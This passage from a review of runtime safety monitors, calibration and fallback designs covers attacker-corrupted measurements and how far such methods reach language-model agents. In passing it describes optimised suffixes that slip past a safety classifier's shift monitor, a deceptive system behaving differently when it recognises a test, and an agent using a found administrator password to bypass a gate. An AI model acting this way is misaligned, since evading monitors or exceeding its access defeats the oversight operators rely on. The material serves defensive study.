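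The remedy is to collect some outcomes, and Solozobov recommends regular audits with labels. If a classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 20%, the ideal test described earlier needs about 10 labelled cases to detect the change. A clinic that follows up one patient in 100 would see about 1,000 patients while collecting those cases, and misdiagnose about 200 of them. The guessed labels that Zhang and colleagues use may help less than usual, because a model trained before the shift guesses according to the old relation. Outcomes can also arrive too late. Consumer loan outcomes take one to three years, so an audit measures how well the model worked when the lender made those loans.

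Even with labels, a monitor can miss a shift if its score discards the relevant information. Suppose a car stops short of the predicted point nine times in ten and overshoots it once in ten. After a brake repair, it overshoots nine times in ten and stops short once, but the errors are the same size. The absolute errors have the same distribution as before, so a martingale that uses them as scores, as WATCH could, can't detect the change. A score that counts only overshoot would reveal it.

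### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which here means inputs from classes absent from training. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm can learn to detect them from familiar examples alone. In deployment, an unknown share α of inputs comes from unfamiliar classes, and the algorithm must classify the familiar inputs and flag the rest. Detection is learnable for a family of distributions if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve as the training data grow. The same rate of improvement must hold for the whole family.

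No algorithm can learn the best rule for flagging unfamiliar inputs under every possible distribution, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. In an extreme case, the training images all show wet roads, and icy roads produce exactly the same images. If a fraction α of the images in deployment show icy roads, a monitor that flags nothing has an error rate of α, and one that flags everything has an error rate of 1 − α. The best rule therefore depends on how common ice is, which no number of wet-road images can reveal. When α is 0.9, a monitor that flags nothing is wrong 90% of the time, while the best rule, flagging everything, is wrong only 10% of the time.

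Even without overlap, detection can't always be learned. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), covers fully connected neural networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. If the familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be any two distributions that don't overlap, these networks can learn detection only when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but far too many for this result to give a practical sample size.

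The prospects for detection are better when designers can narrow down the possibilities. If the familiar distribution has only finitely many candidates, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each candidate, some rule is nearly the best possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that could accompany them. Fang and colleagues expect detection to succeed on images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

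Despite these theorems, detection works reasonably well in practice, according to *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025). The paper shows that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, which drops the requirement for a single rate of improvement in all cases. That helps to explain the practical success, but engineers who don't know which case they face still can't say how much data is enough. For an error budget, they have to calibrate on examples of the departures they want to detect, as in the aircraft-taxiing experiment.

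### Failures in a small group

A monitor can receive every outcome and still miss a serious failure if it averages over too many cases. In the simulated audit by deVadoss in the previous section, a system usually passed even though it failed 15% of the time on one subgroup. To pass, the system had to show that its overall failure rate was below 5%, which allowed up to 11 failures in an audit of 400 cases. On average there were 8.5 failures, and only 0.6 of them came from the subgroup. A larger audit doesn't help, because the overall rate really is below 5%.

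The table shows how the results depend on the subgroup's size when all other cases fail 2% of the time. The last column gives the total number of randomly chosen cases needed for a separate 5% guarantee on the subgroup.

| Subgroup's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Audit size for a subgroup guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 85% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 2.26% | 80% | 15,600 |
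| 5% | 2.65% | 63% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4% | 1,560 |

Each audit in the last column would include about 312 subgroup cases, enough to give a subgroup with a 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing. An audit of 400 cases includes about four from a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases. Even if none of the four fails, the upper limit on the subgroup's failure rate is 60% at the 97.5% confidence level used in the simulation.

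Runtime monitors have the same weakness. If the subgroup's failure rate rises from 2% to 15%, the formula for the ideal test implies that a monitor of the overall rate would need about 71,000 cases to detect the change at δ = 0.05, even if its limit were exactly 2%. A monitor of the subgroup alone would need about 17 subgroup cases, or about 1,700 cases overall.

Designers can therefore audit and monitor important groups separately. If auditors can identify a group's members in advance, they can select 312 of them directly without auditing the other 30,888 cases. The number of cases needed per group grows slowly as groups are added. For one group, the smallest audit that can pass has 72 cases and no failures. If the auditors divide the same failure probability among 100 groups, that minimum rises to 162 cases per group. They have to define the groups before seeing the results, and a group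 that nobody defined gets no guarantee.

### Measurements an attacker can change

An attacker can create ambiguity by corrupting the monitor's measurements. Suppose a car has two speed sensors, one of which may be corrupted. If they read 20 and 30 m/s, the monitor can't tell which is right. With three sensors, the two uncorrupted ones agree, so the monitor can rely on their reading. In general, to tolerate q corrupted channels, the monitor must be able to determine the state from the channels that remain after any 2q are removed. Otherwise, two different states could produce the same readings, each with a different set of q channels corrupted.

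Al-Eryani applies this condition to the mobile networks from the previous section, whose monitors rely partly on handset measurements. The system must prevent overload in cells, the areas that individual base stations serve. In a linear model without measurement noise, a monitor that intervenes only when the state reaches a set boundary can guarantee safety if and only if the condition holds. The proof that the condition is necessary also assumes that the primary controller can drive the network into the hidden dangerous state. With noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, and the guarantee must include the error rate of the test that rejects inconsistent readings.

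Designers can weaken the requirement by narrowing the definition of safety, because the monitor has to determine only whether the system is safe, not its full state. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when safety depended on the load in every cell, two when it depended on a single cell, and three when it depended only on total load. Basing safety on three of the cells brought no improvement over using all six.

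Trusted measurements can help more, because the base station computes them itself and handsets can't forge them. If these alone determine whether the network is safe, the monitor can tolerate every handset measurement being false at once. Three such trusted channels were enough in the simulated network. By the same reasoning, Al-Eryani concludes that a monitor can't tolerate any corrupted channels if it reads only messages from the agents it supervises, because an attacker could reach all of its measurements.

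If the condition fails, the monitor can track every state consistent with the readings and switch to the fallback when any of them is too close to danger. This keeps the system safe as long as the true state is in that set and the fallback works. But an attacker who can push the system to the switching boundary can trigger the fallback at will. At the previous section's rate of one fallback failure per 1,000 uses, an attacker who triggered it every day would add about 0.37 expected failures a year, thirty times the original total in that section's yearly budget.

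The calculated tolerance also depends on an accurate model of the network. In Al-Eryani's tests, a modelling error of less than 1% could change the number of corrupted channels the system can tolerate by a factor of three. Engineers should therefore report both this number and how far the system is from losing the required observability. The analysis covers attackers who corrupt a fixed set of measurements, but not those who compromise the base station.

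## How far does the approach reach general-purpose AI agents?

Most of the systems described so far are machines with a small physical state, such as a position and a speed. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending emails, to carry out a written request. Suppose a company lets such an agent correct addresses and merge duplicate records in its customer database. Each part of the method has a counterpart in this task, but some are much harder to supply than others.

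### What the method needs from a database agent

A database's state is easier to measure than a road surface, because software can read it exactly. A gate can check that a proposed change affects only the customer table, alters at most 200 records and leaves every unpaid invoice attached to a customer. It can't determine whether two entries for J. Smith at the same address belong to one person or to a father and son. If the records look identical in both cases, the limit that Wan and colleagues proved means a gate that allows at most 0.1% of the wrong merges must block at least 99.9% of the right ones.

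Engineers can define a recoverable set if the agent works inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes permanent all at once or not at all. Until the agent commits the transaction, other users normally see the old records, and the fallback only has to discard the changes. The Simplex proof then holds whatever the language model proposes, if the database software works and every action passes through the gate. The proof no longer applies if the agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file and uses it.

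Stopping is therefore safe before the agent commits its changes. Afterwards, the company can restore the old values from a log, as long as nobody else has edited the same records. Restoring a backup from 9 a.m. would also erase every order placed since then. If the warehouse has already sent parcels to the wrong addresses, correcting the database will not bring them back. The company could enlarge the recoverable set by holding parcels for a day after an address change.

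Stopping can also cause harm. An agent moving customer records to a new system might delete each old record before writing the new one. If it stops between the two steps, that customer's record is in neither system. The fallback for this task has to complete or reverse the move, and engineers must verify that code as they would a braking controller.

Calibration takes longer to arrange. If staff check 10 randomly chosen changes a day, they collect the 99 labelled examples needed for a 1% conformal bound in about 10 days. A 0.01% bound needs 9,999 examples, which would take about 1,000 days to collect. The developer may replace the language model several times in that period. Test tasks could provide labels faster, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might recognise features unique to the test environment and behave differently there. Its test results would then not be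 exchangeable with its results in use.

Slow labelling also delays the alarm. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 8%. The ideal test described earlier needs about 57 labelled changes to detect this, which takes nearly six days at 10 labels a day. By then the agent has made about 5,700 changes, of which about 456 are wrong. It is cheap to keep the old values for a week but expensive to hold every parcel that long.

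### A monitor for safety classifiers

A monitor that needs no labels can react sooner. Many language-model systems use a safety classifier to score how likely a prompt is to be harmful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that checks these scores for a shift. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them exceeds a threshold.

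The study covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two built on larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts;
- prompts that mix languages;
- long texts containing harmful passages;
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules;
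- harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier.

With two window sizes and 20 random seeds, this made 800 configurations. The monitor succeeded if it raised an alarm after the shift and none in a matching stream without a shift. It did so in 694 configurations, or 86.8%. All 106 failures were false alarms, because every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm. An earlier version of the paper reported a success rate of 86.6%, before Leong corrected two errors in the detector code.

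The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the smaller window and 45.6 with the larger one. It ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on mixed languages. With such a monitor, the database agent could carry out dozens of shifted requests before the alarm, and the company would have to be able to undo them all.

The 86.8% success rate was measured on constructed shifts and doesn't bound the miss rate in deployment. The streams changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, so even a classifier that scored every prompt correctly would have triggered the alarm. The experiment shows that the monitor detects a change in scores, but not that it detects a loss of accuracy. In the long-text condition, the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 examples.

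Subtler shifts were harder to detect. In a simulation that mixed shifted prompts into ordinary traffic, the monitor detected them 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the stream. Leong also tested 22 prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. Most received scores like those of harmless prompts, and DeBERTa's monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. A service that receives 50,000 prompts a day handles the equivalent of 100 such streams, so even the 2% rate would mean about two false alarms a day. When Leong used a wider mix of harmless prompts, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on that mix lowered it to 2.6%.

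### How much coverage recalibration recovered

Leong separately tested a possible response to an alarm, in which the system estimates importance weights and uses them to recalibrate a conformal threshold with a coverage target of 90%. For each of the three shifts in this test, the table shows how many percentage points of coverage were lost and how many the weights recovered.

| Classifier | Jailbreaks: lost, recovered | Paraphrases: lost, recovered | Optimised suffixes: lost, recovered |
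|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 8.5, 16.0 | 51.5, 39.0 | 32.5, 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 9.0, 2.0 | 51.5, 0.5 | None (rose by 2.0), 0 |
| Llama Guard | 35.0, 2.0 | 71.5, 1.5 | 26.0, 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 22.5, 7.5 | 72.5, 0.5 | 44.5, 6.0 |

The weights did little for any classifier except DeBERTa. The classifiers represent each prompt with 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so for the other three classifiers the model that estimates the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly. It gave every calibration point the minimum weight of 0.1, and equal weights carry no information about the shift. A high effective sample size is normally a good sign, but here it was 300 out of 300 only because the weights were equal.

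Compressing each representation to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised coverage on jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't measure coverage with this compression on the other shifts.

Even if the method recovered coverage well in this test, that wouldn't establish a guarantee. The calibration prompts were all harmless and Leong labelled every shifted prompt harmful, so the classes changed along with the inputs, which violates the covariate-shift assumption. The method also gave each new prompt a fixed weight, whereas the construction of Tibshirani and colleagues gives each prompt its own. DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreaks rose to 98.5%, higher than before the shift, but Leong didn't measure how often the method covered the correct label by including both "harmful" and "harmless" in the prediction set.

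### The Shonan agenda

A classifier and its monitor don't provide a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a Simplex-type design for systems that contain foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The agenda covers vehicles, drones and robots, but not agents that act only through software.

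In the proposed design, foundation models help interpret sensor data and plan actions but don't control the machine directly. Their output feeds a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, their relations and the uncertainty about each. Contracts state what each component assumes and what it should deliver. A runtime monitor checks these conditions and triggers either a correction to a single action or a switch to a verified controller.

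Researchers have built several of the parts, mostly as separate systems.

| Part of the design | Built | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| World model | NeuroSymLand converts a drone's perception into facts about landing sites, with probabilities | Interfaces that pass on the evidence and uncertainty behind each fact |
| Testing | TARGET turns written traffic rules into driving scenarios | Rules for combining test results and proofs into one claim about the system |
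| Runtime control | RusTReach combines learned navigation with real-time prediction of reachable states | A Simplex layer that uses monitors, constraints and thresholds from all the other parts |
| Certification | None cited for a complete system | Safety cases that engineers update during operation |

Zheng and colleagues report no experiment on the complete design, so there is no measured miss rate or fallback failure rate to put in an error budget. They also state that alarm thresholds set by testing aren't formal guarantees. The symbolic world model can also be wrong. If it leaves out a pedestrian, a planner may prove its route safe for a scene that doesn't match the real street.

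Zheng and colleagues argue that deployment needn't wait for full verification of a general-purpose model. They recommend starting with tasks whose results an independent program can check. Later stages would combine the evidence across whole systems and certify autonomous machines. Engineers would try to verify the foundation models themselves only after that, beginning with small or specialised ones.

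The starting point suits parts of the database task. A language model could write a change together with a proof that the change alters only the listed fields, and a small checker could verify the proof without trusting the model. But a checker can't tell from the records alone whether a change merges only genuine duplicates. *Ivan presents LLM confidence calibration at Shonan*, from the University of Florida's Safe Autonomous Systems lab, lists where specifications for language models come from among the seminar's prominent debates.

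### Can anyone model an open-ended environment?

The difficulty of writing such rules is part of a wider dispute about guaranteed safe AI. As the first section described, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that all safety methods rest on assumptions and that engineers can monitor the explicit ones. They add that extensive testing can still miss serious weaknesses. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. But their definition of a guaranteed safe system is demanding, because the system's world model should include every potential future effect that matters to the safety specification.

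In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody will soon build such models for the most serious AI threats. Proofs apply to symbols, and physical systems can depart from their symbolic descriptions. Engineers used formal verification to check software on the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proofs didn't cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk. Eliminating every software fault would therefore reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

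Living things are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposals concern narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make particular pathogens. A list of known pathogens is much easier to specify than "harmful DNA", but a guarantee based on it wouldn't cover a new virus.

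The two sides are closer on some points than they appear. Dickson mainly attacks guarantees of zero failures, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of harm. Dickson expects formal verification to improve autonomous cars through real-time proofs about approximate world models, which is close to what a Simplex decision module does, but he denies that such proofs give strong guarantees about the physical world. In the risk ledger of Wan and colleagues, this dispute is about η, the limit on the probability that the design-time certificate fails. Making an assumption explicit doesn't supply a value for η, and a monitor helps only if the failure shows up in its data in time.

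How far the approach reaches also depends on what the specification covers. In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, one commenter considers it feasible to prove that a program stays within the behaviour its owner allows. It is harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's MySQL database server, because the proof would need a model of every system the program might affect. For the company's agent, "change only these fields" is therefore a realistic specification, but "harm no customer" requires a model of what people and other software do with the records.

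Omohundro, whose work with Tegmark is also criticised by Dickson, replies in the same discussion that designers can build systems that are easy to verify, so they needn't verify arbitrary ones. He concentrates on protecting software, cryptography and hardware from specified classes of attacker. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Systems designed to be easy to verify might still be checked efficiently, so this result does little to refute Omohundro.

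### Evidence that could change minds

Investigating serious real-world failures could test the central disagreement. For each failure, investigators could ask whether a stated assumption had stopped holding and whether a monitor could have detected this in time for the fallback to act. If most failures happened while every stated assumption held, that would support the critics, because the world models would have left out something that mattered. If a monitor could usually have detected a violated assumption in time, the proponents would have evidence that monitoring explicit assumptions works outside simple environments.

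A successful prediction would be stronger evidence for the proponents. The company could publish a limit on harmful changes before deployment, then have outside auditors check random samples after a model update and after the agent receives new kinds of requests. The trial should also include testers who look for ways around the gate and an agent that retries after each rejection, since repeated proposals can raise the risk. Success would support the method for similar software tasks, but to answer Dickson's main objection, proponents would need a physical system whose predicted failure limit held through years of use in changing conditions.

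Better tools for checking learned models could also change opinions. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes software that extracts an algorithm from a neural network as Python code, which the researchers then prove correct. Their example is adding numbers. Doing the same for the part of an agent that decides which records to merge would be far more persuasive, though the proof would still need a correct definition of a duplicate record.

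The guarantees will also cover little of what agents do if gates block so much useful work that companies routinely bypass them. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, favours formally verified software but argues that using it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's turn towards security-critical software won't settle the dispute, because critics already expect proofs to help there.
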